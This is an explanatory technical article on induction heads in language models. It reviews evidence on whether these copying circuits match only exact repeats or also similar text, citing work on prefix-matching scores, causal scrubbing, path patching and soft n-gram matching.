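# Fuzzy Induction: Whether Copying Circuits in Language Models Match Similar Text or Only Exact Repeats

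## How an induction circuit finds and copies an exact repeat

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" comes up again, the head makes "Sally" more likely as the next word. The name comes from inductive reasoning, which here means inferring that B will probably follow A because it did before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the mechanism in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads also work when the earlier text is merely similar, and that this looser copying accounts for most of what large models learn from their prompts.

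Copying from similar text, rather than only from exact repeats, is usually called fuzzy induction. It is hard to tell whether a given head does this, because "similar" can mean several things and because the head finds the earlier passage and copies from it in separate operations. Both points are easiest to see with exact repeats.

### Tokens and attention heads

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. How a word is divided can depend on details as small as whether a space precedes it. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, "Ralph" with a space in front of it may be a single token, while the same name at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". So text that looks repeated to a human reader may not contain the same tokens each time.

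At every position, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a representation of the token there, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while the rest of the model works on one position at a time.

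Write x(i) for the vector at position i. A head multiplies it by one learned matrix to get a query, q(i), and by another to get a key, k(i). For position i and each position j up to and including i, the head takes the dot product q(i) · k(j), which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It then rescales these products into weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. To attend to a position is to give it a large weight. The head's output at position i is

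output(i) = W_O W_V Σ_j A(i, j) x(j),

where W_V and W_O are two more learned matrices. The query and key matrices settle where the head attends, and the value and output matrices settle what it writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues call the two halves the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. They are separable in a strong sense: for a given weight on "Sally", the head writes the same thing whatever produced that weight. The separation has costs. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay", since it cannot make what it copies depend on the word it is copying to.

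### Two heads and a repeated name

Anthropic researchers have used the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" as a test case. If each word is one token, a head at the final "Aunt" has to attend to the earlier "Sally" to predict "Sally" again, and it has to recognize that token by the word before it. But a single head computes its attention weights only from the vectors at the two positions concerned, and the initial vector for "Sally" contains no information about the preceding word. Models with one layer of attention therefore do not form induction heads.

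With two layers, an earlier head can supply the missing fact. The previous-token head, in the first layer, attends from each position to the one just before it and adds information about that token to the current position. Each position then carries a label recording what came before it. The induction head, in the second layer, builds its keys from these labels and its query from the current token. The dot product is large where the label matches the current token:

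| Position | Label from the previous-token head | Match with the final "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|
| first "Aunt" | "visiting" | no |
| "Sally" | "Aunt" | yes |
| full stop | "Sally" | no |
| "sad" | "feeling" | no |

The attention weight therefore falls on "Sally", the token right after the earlier "Aunt". The labels have already shifted the information by one place, so the head doesn't have to find "Aunt" and then step forward. The output-value circuit then raises the logit of the attended token. If no label matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

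The circuit would treat "Aunt Sally" the same way as two tokens that had never appeared together in the training data, because it doesn't use a table of word pairs.

Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the model's weights. Multiplying the matrices along each path gives a large table of how strongly every token promotes every other. If the table has positive eigenvalues, certain groups of tokens promote themselves, which is roughly what matching (in the query-key circuit) and copying (in the output-value circuit) require. All the induction heads in their two-layer model scored near the maximum for positive eigenvalues in both circuits. They cautioned that positive eigenvalues show that a matrix copies on average, and that it may do the opposite for some tokens.

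### The test on random tokens

Reading weights in this way becomes very hard in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on a repeated string of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the earlier copy of the token that comes next in the repeat (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's logit (copying).

The prefix-matching score puts a number on the first property. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write it out for a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same tokens again, without the last:

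score = (1 / (s − 1)) Σ A(s + i, i + 1), with i running from 1 to s − 1.

If the repeated block is s = 4 tokens long, position 5 repeats the first token, and the score counts the attention weight that the head gives from there to position 2, which holds the token that came next the first time. Similarly, positions 6 and 7 should attend to positions 3 and 4. A head that always put all its attention on the correct position would score 1. The procedure varies a little between studies. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens repeated four times, excluding the most common and rarest tokens, and averaged the score over ten such texts.

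To compute the copying score, they ran each head on 25 random tokens and converted its output directly into changes in the logits, ignoring any effects through later layers. They then compared how much the head raised the logit of the token it attended to with how much it raised the logits of all the tokens in the sample. The score ranges from −1, for a head that raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the logit of the attended token.

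Both scores are continuous, so the cutoff for calling a head an induction head is a convention. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) set its cutoff at the 95th percentile of each score in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads. About 51 heads pass the cutoff for each score, but only seven passed both. So even on exact repeats, a head that finds the right place often does not visibly copy from it, and vice versa.

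The test uses random tokens because a much simpler head could pass on ordinary text. For example, a head might attend from "Barack" to any earlier "Obama" because "Obama" often follows "Barack" in English. It would look like an induction head even though it didn't check which token came before that "Obama". Random tokens remove such regularities. Elhage and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest test one could give, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives much the same reason for using it.

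Using random strings makes the test clean but uninformative about similar text, because every earlier token is either identical to the current one or, barring accidents, unrelated to it. A head that responds only to the identical token and a head that responds to any token with the same meaning will both attend to the exact repeat, and can get the same score. A head that responds only in meaningful text may get a low score and be left out of the study.

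In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 using a version of the score computed on ordinary text. The score helped them find useful heads, but it did not track fuzzy induction because it counts only matches between identical tokens. Heads in early layers often copied literally, while heads in the middle layers tended to match more loosely.

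A high score can mislead too. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Several groups of heads in that circuit move a name to the end of the sentence, and on repeated random tokens most of them also write in the direction of the correct next token. Repeating may be the only useful thing a context-reading head can do when the text has no meaning.

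### One name for two things

"Induction head" thus has two definitions. The mechanistic one refers to the two-head circuit, which researchers have identified in the weights of two-layer, attention-only toy models. The behavioural one refers to any head, in a model of any size, that passes the random-token test. A head that fits the mechanistic definition should also pass the test, but passing the test does not show that a head fits that definition, and assuming that it does causes much confusion.

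Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of another mechanism that can produce the same behaviour. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the position right after it. This mechanism doesn't need each position to store information about the token before it.

The two-head account is incomplete even for the toy models. After publication, Anthropic found a bug behind one diagram in the 2021 paper, and the corrected version shows that two of the model's induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one. In a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research studied two-layer models, which are about the simplest that can have induction heads. He replaced a head's real attention with an idealised rule and measured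 how much of the damage from deleting the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, the rule avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to exact matches of one token, or to the start of the text if there were none, avoided about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row avoided another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained. Redwood's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* likewise started from a naive version of the two-head account and ended without one that humans could fully understand.

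Large models depart further from the diagram. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The researchers broke the attention scores down into features, which are directions in the model's vectors that researchers can describe. In a step resembling the previous-token step, heads at the first "Sally" attended to "Aunt" and copied the information that the previous token was "Aunt". But they did so largely because "Sally" is a first name and "Aunt" is the kind of title that precedes one. The heads that later attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" in the query-key circuits of selected heads, the model stopped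 repeating the name and offered generic aunt names.

That prompt contains an exact repeat, and the model gives the same answer the toy circuit would, even though the model's matching was already partly based on meaning. The toy circuit is therefore not evidence that a head in a large model matches only identical tokens, and a behavioural score does not show how the head works. Claims about what induction heads do for large models rest on the behavioural definition, but they are persuasive because of the clear picture that comes from the mechanistic one.

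### Four ways a repeat can be inexact

Exact induction follows the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B]: if B followed A earlier, the model predicts B when A appears again. Olsson and colleagues write the fuzzy form as [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B "in some space". The architecture allows fuzzy matching because attention scores are dot products, so a key that nearly lines up with the query gets nearly the full score. How close a match a head needs depends on what its queries and keys represent, and the vectors in later layers can represent much more than a token's identity.

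The asterisk hides at least four different relations between the earlier text and the current text.

- Some of the preceding tokens differ. An article has "On Monday the committee approved the budget" and later "On Tuesday the committee approved the". The last four words agree, and the day before them does not. The minimal circuit has no way to register this, because it compares one token and finds an identical "the" in several places. Partial agreement means something only for a head that takes in a longer stretch, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found evidence that some induction heads match long prefixes and others short ones.
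- A similar token stands in for the original. "National" with a space in front and "National" without one are different tokens. In a model that Şahin and colleagues trained, their initial vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.84, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.
- The wording differs but the meaning is the same. "The physician lives in Leeds" comes first, and then "The doctor's home is in". Here no token-by-token comparison lines the two sentences up.
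- Only the role or the relation is the same. Luger and colleagues found heads that match "aunt" with "uncle", and the first item of one list with the first item of another. Two first items may have nothing in common except their place.

Matching by relation and matching by similarity can overlap. "Aunt" and "uncle" are opposite members of a pair, but they also occur in similar sentences and are likely to have similar vectors. A head that links them could be using either the relation or the similarity, so an experiment has to be designed to tell the two apart.

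All four concern how the head matches A\* to A. A different half of the head does the copying, so copying can be strict or loose independently of the matching. One of the heads in Luger and colleagues combines loose matching with strict copying. In a poem with one line ending in "dream", it attends from "gleam" to the line break that followed "dream". The features behind the match represent an "ee" sound rather than a particular word, but the head copies the line break as literally as the toy circuit does. Scherlis's two-layer heads lean towards strict matching and loose copying. An exact-match rule accounted for most of where they attended, yet their output-value circuits also promoted tokens similar in meaning to the attended one. In larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without reproducing any token. To translate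 English into French by fuzzy induction, a head would need both loose matching and loose copying. It would have to find the English word that corresponds to the current French one, then promote the French for whatever came next.

### Measuring what copying contributes

In-context learning is an improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. One of the two ways researchers measure it is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a handful of worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt use prompts with ten input-output pairs followed by a new input, and average the accuracy over 19 tasks with 100 prompts each.

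The other measure, token-loss difference, needs no tasks. A model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. The measure is the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th, so a positive value means the model predicts better when it has more preceding text. (Olsson and colleagues, who introduced this version, subtract in the opposite order.) A difference of 0.4 means the probability of the right token is typically about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

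A model could gain a lot on token-loss difference from literal copying and still be poor at learning a task from examples. Long documents repeat names and stock phrases, and each repeat the model copies correctly lowers the loss late in the text. Şahin and colleagues found that in 41.7 billion tokens of training text, a model could predict 31.7% of tokens by finding the previous two-token match and copying. Yin and Steinhardt chose the name "token-loss difference" to stop people from using "in-context learning" for both this measure and learning a task from examples.

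Tasks divide similarly into extractive and abstractive ones. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt. Given "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the model should reply "pen", the first item of the list. In an abstractive task, the answer has to come from elsewhere. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model should reply "Cairo", which literal copying cannot produce. But when an abstractive task has only a few possible answers, the right one may appear among the examples by chance, where it could be copied. Şahin and colleagues therefore also ran their abstractive tasks with no examples that shared the test question's answer.

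Researchers test whether a head causes a behaviour by ablating it, which means removing its contribution. They either set its output to zero or substitute its average output, which keeps later layers closer to the inputs they normally receive. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a version that first records where every head attends, then holds those patterns fixed while deleting one head's output. Deleting a previous-token head this way would leave the induction head attending to the right place, so the damage would look smaller than it is. Other heads can also compensate for the missing one. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all heads to change the "Aunt Sally" completion, which they attributed to later heads taking over when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many were enough. A small effect from ablating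 one head is therefore weak evidence that the head plays no part in the behaviour.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) describes three runs. First, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the internal values. Then it processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". Finally, it processes the Colosseum prompt again with one of its values replaced by the saved value from the first run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the saved value carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate where the model stores the prompt's language, not where it stores the landmark. Researchers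 can use patching to test what information a copying head carries forward. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) used interventions of this kind to separate heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word made of several tokens.

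## The first evidence that copying heads also match similar text

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that copying circuits also work on text that is merely similar, and that these circuits account for most in-context learning, which they measured by token-loss difference. Either proposal could be true without the other. A model might contain heads that match similar text even though most of its in-context learning comes from something else, or most of it might come from heads that copy only exact repeats.

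The researchers called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and they graded it by the kind of model:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

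MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process each position separately. In a model without them, each head adds a nearly independent term to the logits once the attention patterns are fixed, so deleting a head measures its contribution fairly directly. An MLP layer can combine what several heads have written, and then the damage from deleting one head no longer equals its contribution. The researchers ran these ablations only in models of up to six layers, because larger models have more heads to delete and each run takes more compute.

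### What happened during training

Much of the evidence comes from tracking 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, token-loss difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4 within a few billion tokens, then stayed there. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, improved little. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key could mix with the previous token's key, which allows a single layer to do induction. With this change, one-layer models made the jump too, and two-layer models made it earlier. Deleting the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of the token-loss difference. More than 75% of the final difference formed during the window, but Olsson and colleagues warned against crediting induction heads with all of it. Models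 may have been learning at that point to use one layer's output in another, which other mechanisms would need as well as induction heads. The evidence on timing is weaker for the large models because the team had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each.

None of this shows that the heads match similar text. The prefix-matching score uses random tokens, so it measures when exact copying appears. The researchers also compared predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter novel before and after the jump, and most of the changes were at repeated tokens. One model got much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copied only exact repeats would produce both changes.

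The final value of about 0.4 is harder to interpret because it was roughly the same for a two-layer model and the model with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues took continuities like this as a sign that small and large models use the same mechanism. But a two-layer model has little room to build abstract representations, so if abstract matching added much to token-loss difference, the large models would probably score higher. They did predict better than small models at every position, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens. Reducing loss by another 0.4 is probably harder from that lower starting point, so the large models may reach the same score in a different way, though token-loss difference can't show whether they do.

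### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues looked for direct evidence of loose matching in individual heads of their largest model, which has 40 layers of 40 heads each. They presented three heads that match prefixes and copy on repeated random tokens, which makes them induction heads by the behavioural definition. Two of the three also do something more abstract on meaningful text.

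| Head | Layer | Copying score (−1 to 1) | Prefix-matching score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 in the table, 26 in the text | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal head behaves like the toy circuit. In the Harry Potter passage, it predicts repeated names and the phrase "a small son" by attending to their earlier occurrences.

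The researchers tested the translation head on a sentence about the largest temple someone has ever seen, written in English, then French, then German. At each word of a translation, the head tends to attend to the word in an earlier language that corresponds to the next word of the translation. At the German "größte", for example, it would attend to the English "temple", which follows "largest", and the model should continue with "Tempel". Plotted as a grid, the attention weights follow a diagonal that bends where the languages differ in word order or number of tokens.

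The wandering complicates the simple picture of fuzzy induction. The German sentence ends "ich je gesehen habe", literally "I ever seen have". A head that matched "ich" to the English "I" and attended to whatever came next would attend to the "have" in "I've", but the German continues with "je", meaning "ever". To get such cases right, the head would need information about German word order as well as a looser way of matching words. The attention pattern does not show where that information would come from.

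The low copying score is a second complication. Even when the head attends to the corresponding word, its output does not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, although its direct effects favour the right words on the whole. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process the output further. That would make sense if the head passes on a word's meaning and other components convert it into German, as later work on concept induction heads proposed. The score may also be misleading, because the researchers mistakenly left the start-of-text token out of the copying test. They noted that without it, some heads that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores.

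The pattern-matching head comes closer to learning a rule from examples. The researchers generated lines of text that each contain two words, a colon and a label. The label depends on what kinds of words they are:

| First word | Second word is an animal | Second word is a fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 2 | 3 |

So the label is 1 for "June grape" and 2 for "purple frog". To predict a label by induction, the head has to attend from the colon to an earlier line of the same kind. Across a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention from the colons on correct positions. From "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different label.

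Simple forms of exact matching would do worse. A head that matched only the colon would find one in every line, so if the four kinds of line were equally common, about 25% of its attention would go to correct ones. A head that also required one of the two words to be identical would reach only about 50%. If the shared word is "bird", for example, the earlier line's second word is an animal, but its first could be a month or a colour. Occasional repeats of a whole line would raise that figure a little ("March fish" appears twice in the published example). So 65% is good evidence that the head's matching reflects categories of words. The head can still copy literally, because the label it needs is already in the prompt.

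Olsson and colleagues list this head in layer 8 in their table of scores but place it in layer 26 in their text, so its location is unclear. The location affects how the head might work, because a head in layer 26 can use the output of more than three times as many earlier layers as one in layer 8, and any of those layers might have encoded that a bird is an animal.

### How far three examples go

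The researchers picked these three heads by hand from the model's 1,600. They called the examples anecdotal and rated this part of their case as showing only plausibility, though they mentioned finding many other induction heads that can translate. The examples therefore show that one head can do both exact and loose matching, but they don't show how many heads do. They also provide little evidence about heads that match similar text but fail on random tokens, because a head had to pass the random-token test to be included.

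The evidence is also mainly about attention. The 65% figure measures where the pattern-matching head attends, and a head can attend to the right token without making it more likely. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that score well on prefix matching but have negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that an exact repeat would predict, but mostly raise the logits of other tokens. The translation head's attention and output differ enough that attention alone is a poor guide to what the head contributes.

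Deleting the pattern-matching head and checking whether the model got worse at predicting labels could have tested whether the head's attention matters for the task. Without that test, the head might be one of several that attend to the same lines, or the model might find the label some other way. The ablations in small models can't replace this test because they measured the effect on token-loss difference in ordinary text, where exact repeats are common.

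Large models also have more heads available for other mechanisms. The alternative Olsson and colleagues found most compelling was that many kinds of heads that build on earlier heads form at the same time as induction heads, and that above some model size these other heads together contribute more than induction heads do. The three examples also fit this alternative. They make it plausible that large models copy loosely, but they add little support for the claim that loose copying explains most in-context learning.

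### Why one head might do both

Olsson and colleagues offered two explanations for why a head that repeats random tokens might also translate. One is that loose matching is the general rule and exact copying is a special case. They pointed out that translating English into English is the same as copying. On this view, an induction head works like a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts by finding the most similar past case and reusing its outcome. If an identical token occurred earlier, it will normally be the most similar one, so the head copies what followed it. Otherwise, the head uses the closest match it can find.

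The other explanation is that what the head matches depends on which inputs it reads. When it reads mostly the tokens' initial vectors, it matches identical tokens. But earlier layers may have added a representation that an English word shares with its French translation, and a head that reads this representation will match text across languages.

These explanations overlap, because a head can only treat "temple" and "Tempel" as near neighbours if something in the model has already represented them similarly. A researcher could still distinguish between the explanations by cutting the translation head off from everything earlier layers had written except the labels recording the previous token. If the head copies literally through one set of inputs and translates through another, it should stop translating but still repeat random tokens. If it uses one general rule on one set of inputs, both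 abilities should suffer.

Olsson and colleagues lacked the tools to analyze the inner workings of such a head. They suspected that it does something more complex than compare one previous token, and that it matches and copies linguistic features instead of particular tokens. Later work by Kamath and colleagues on the "Aunt Sally" prompt suggests that a head can use both kinds of input at once.

### How much exact matching explains in a small model

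If loose matching depends on representations that build up over many layers, a two-layer model without MLP layers should show little of it. Such a model is also small enough for researchers to check how much of an induction head's behaviour the exact rule explains.

Adam Scherlis's replication, published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, gives the most direct estimate of how much loose matching contributes. His exact-match rules accounted for about 65% of an induction head's effect when they matched one token and about 75% when they matched two. Loose matching could account for at most roughly the remaining quarter, and other behaviour may explain some or all of that.

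Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from the same year, tested which paths through the model carry the information that induction heads use. A researcher states which connections in the model matter for a behaviour, and the method replaces the values passing along all the others with values the model computed on other, randomly chosen texts. If the researcher is right, the model's predictions should hardly change. Redwood preferred this to setting values to zero because it keeps each component's outputs typical while removing any information about the right answer.

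The researchers applied the method to two induction heads in a model with two layers of eight heads each. They used test texts ending in tokens after which copying from an exact repeat often helps. When the two heads processed unrelated text instead, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this difference it recovered.

Their naive hypothesis was the standard two-head circuit, which makes a claim about each of the induction head's inputs:

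- The query depends only on the initial vector of the current token. Tested alone, this recovered 51% of the difference.
- The key depends only on what the previous-token head wrote about the preceding token. This recovered 79%.
- The value, from which the head copies, depends only on the initial vector of the attended token. This recovered 90%.

Together, the three claims recovered only 35%.

This score is much lower than Scherlis's 65%, but the two experiments measure different things. He changed where the head attended, while causal scrubbing changed what information reached it. The naive hypothesis would score poorly even for a head that matched identical tokens perfectly, if that head got the current token's identity partly from another head's output. It would score fully for a head that matched "doctor" with "physician", provided the two words had similar initial vectors. A low score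 therefore shows that the circuit has more connections than the diagram, but it is little evidence of how exact the matching is.

The researchers then added connections and tested again:

| What the hypothesis allows | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| The two-head circuit only | 35% |
| Also what first-layer heads typically write about the relevant token | 62% |
| Also a comparison of three consecutive tokens instead of one | 76% |
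| Also a correction for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token | 86% |

The first addition arises because many first-layer heads attend partly to the token at their own position and write a transformed copy of it, which the induction heads can then use. The second means that these heads compare more than one token, as Scherlis's did. Neither requires the heads to match similar words. The third may be connected to looser matching, because one of the heads that attend to repeats also attended from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party". The researchers suspected that this was related to "soft induction", their term for learning from a pair AB that tokens like A tend to come before tokens like B, but they didn't test this.

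Causal scrubbing is also poorly suited to finding loose matching on these texts, because it cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in its data. The texts were chosen because exact repeats are useful in them, and an earlier token identical to the current one usually also has the same meaning. A head that detects the same token will therefore often look like a head that detects the same meaning.

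The percentages are hard to interpret. A few months after publication, the Redwood Research team said in a comment that it regretted assuming their meaning was clear. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but it was unclear whether lower scores meant "mostly right" or "basically useless". In another comment, one of the team's authors concluded that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later ran formal statistical tests on several published circuits, and the induction circuit passed two of the three idealised tests.

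Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, examined more closely what the standard account leaves out. They studied a two-layer model of the same design with a simpler method and a stricter score. They used web text without selecting tokens where induction helps, and counted the absolute change in loss at every token, so better predictions at some tokens could not cancel worse ones at others. The two-head circuit explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Allowing for the other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, and a window of three tokens raised it to 55.2%.

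To find the rest, they removed everything outside their account from the model and looked for tokens it then predicted worse. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, these were often tokens that had appeared before, such as "Newport" and the "Bat" in his surname. They proposed that one of the two induction heads also copies earlier tokens by attending to each according to how likely it is to recur, regardless of what came before it. They called this parroting. The three-token account explained about 76% of the effect on text where induction helps, but only about 46% where copying any earlier token helps. Adding the connections that parroting requires brought the overall figure to 73.5%.

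Parroting is copying without prefix matching. The head raises the probability of "Newport" because "Newport" is the kind of word that comes up again, without needing to find an earlier passage that resembles the current one. If the heads Scherlis studied also parroted, some of the quarter his exact-match rules left unexplained would not come from matching similar text.

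## Matching when only some of the preceding tokens agree

The induction heads in these two-layer models compared up to three consecutive tokens. The more tokens a head compares, the more often only some of them will agree with an earlier passage. The head could ignore these partial repeats or give them less weight than full ones. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out how an induction circuit could give partial repeats less weight, and found that small transformers learn to do this. They call it soft context matching.

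### A task with known probabilities

The researchers generated sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. Each sequence uses a new table of these probabilities, so a model cannot memorize the table during training and has to estimate it from the sequence. The experiments used k = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, which gives 25 possible pairs, so a sequence of 32 tokens contains each pair only about once on average.

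A model that counted only exact repeats would do badly here. After seeing a pair once, it would assign probability 1 to the same token following next time, and after a new pair it would have no counts to predict from. Designers of n-gram models, which predict text by counting runs of n tokens, addressed this problem decades ago with smoothing, which moves some probability from continuations the model has seen to ones it has not. Add-α smoothing adds a small constant, α, to every count. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes the predictions from long contexts with those from shorter ones, which recur more often.

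Which method works better depends on how the tables are generated, and D'Angelo and colleagues generated them in two ways. For the independent tables, they drew the probabilities for each pair of tokens separately. If the tokens were words, what followed "a cat" would be no evidence about what follows "the cat". For these tables, add-α smoothing with the right α is the best possible strategy. For the hierarchical tables, they centred the probabilities for each pair on a set of probabilities for its latest token alone, so everything that has followed "cat" is some evidence about what will follow "the cat".

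### How the circuit counts partial repeats

The first layer of the circuit has k copying heads. One attends to the token one place back, the next to the token two places back, and so on. Each position then holds its own token and the k tokens before it. The second layer has a single matching head, which compares the last k tokens of the text with the k tokens before each earlier position s. The match mask, M_s, is the set of places where the two agree. It contains 1 if the latest token equals the token just before s, 2 if the second-latest token equals the token two places before s, and so on.

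Each agreement adds a number β_r to the head's attention score for that position. Turning scores into attention weights involves raising e to the power of each score, so position s counts with weight

w(s) = exp( Σ β_r ), summing over the places r in M_s.

The predicted probability of a token m is its share of the total weight:

P(m) = (sum of w(s) over positions that hold m) / (sum of w(s) over all positions).

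Positions with fewer than k tokens before them are left out. The head copies as literally as the original circuit does, because it passes on exactly the tokens it attends to.

Suppose a text ends in "the cat", and k = 2. Earlier in the text, "the cat" came up once, before "sat". "Cat" came up three more times after some other word, each time before "ran". At five other positions neither token agrees, and those positions hold neither "sat" nor "ran". If both places have the same β, the weights are:

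| Earlier positions | What agrees | Total weight, e^β = 4 | Total weight, e^β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "sat" | both tokens | 16 | 400 |
| Three "ran" | latest token only | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 20 = 60 |
| Five others | neither | 5 | 5 |
| **Probability of "sat"** | | 48% | 86% |
| **Probability of "ran"** | | 36% | 13% |

As β grows, the single full match takes all the weight and the circuit becomes an exact counter, which would give "sat" 100% based on one example. When β is zero, every position counts equally and the circuit predicts each token in proportion to how often it has appeared. The standard induction head, which compares one token, corresponds to a large β for the latest token and zero for the one before. It would find four matches and give "ran" 75%.

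The balance between full and partial matches also depends on the text. With e^β = 4 and no full match, "ran" would get 12/17, or 71%. With ten full matches instead of one, all followed by "sat", "sat" would get 90%. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing normally fixes the weight of each context length in advance, whereas this circuit relies more on shorter matches when longer ones are scarcer.

Unlike the classical methods, it also tolerates gaps in the match. In the earlier example, "On Monday the committee approved the budget" precedes "On Tuesday the committee approved the". A classical n-gram model shortens its context from the far end, so its match would stop at "Monday" and never include "On". For a circuit with k = 6, five of the six tokens before "budget" would match, and "On" would count as much as any other if the βs were equal.

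The circuit can match when only some of the preceding tokens agree, but it still checks whether the tokens in each pair are identical. Replacing "cat" with "kitten" would therefore count as a complete mismatch, just as replacing it with "budget" would.

### What a start-of-text token adds

When nothing matches, an induction head can attend to the special token at the start of the text. In the circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues, that token can also implement add-α smoothing. They gave it a vector that contains an equal amount of every token in the vocabulary, V, so attending to it with weight e^κ adds e^κ/|V| to each token's total, whatever the text contains.

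If β is very large and κ is set to match, the formula becomes

P(m) = (N(m) + α) / (N + α|V|),

where N is the number of full matches and N(m) is the number of those followed by m. With a vocabulary of five and α = 1, one full match before "sat" gives "sat" 2/6, or 33%, and every other token 17%. The circuit is no longer overconfident, but it gives "ran" no more than a token that has never followed "cat". That is right when the tables are independent and wasteful when they are hierarchical.

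### What trained transformers learned

D'Angelo and colleagues compared the hand-built circuit with trained models by measuring how far each one's predictions were from the true probabilities. Most of these models had a simplified architecture with no MLP layers. It stores each layer's output alongside the earlier ones instead of adding it to them, which makes the weights easier to read.

On independent tables without a start token, the hand-built circuit with a very large β made the same errors as exact counting, and these were large in short sequences. When the researchers adjusted β to the sequence length, the circuit's predictions came close to the best possible. Trained transformers also came close. The researchers' approximate formula for β gives an e^β of about 5 for 32 tokens and about 85 for 1,024. Longer sequences contain more exact repeats, so the circuit needs partial ones less.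 With a start token, both the hand-built circuit and the trained models came close to the best possible predictions at every length, even with a very large β in the hand-built circuit.

The hierarchical tables are the better test of soft matching, because partial repeats are informative there. The researchers also trained a standard two-layer transformer, with MLP layers and learned token vectors, on this task. It did about as well as the simplified model and the hand-built circuit, and all three clearly beat add-α smoothing at every α tested. Training adjusted only two numbers in the hand-built circuit, β₁ and β₂, so its similar performance is good evidence that the less constrained models mostly learned soft matching. Their attention patterns support this. In the standard transformer too, the first-layer heads copied from one and two places back, and the second-layer head spread its attention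 over full and partial matches.

Training gave the latest token more weight than the older one (β₁ > β₂). This makes sense for hierarchical tables, where pairs that share their latest token have related probabilities and pairs that share only the older token generally do not.

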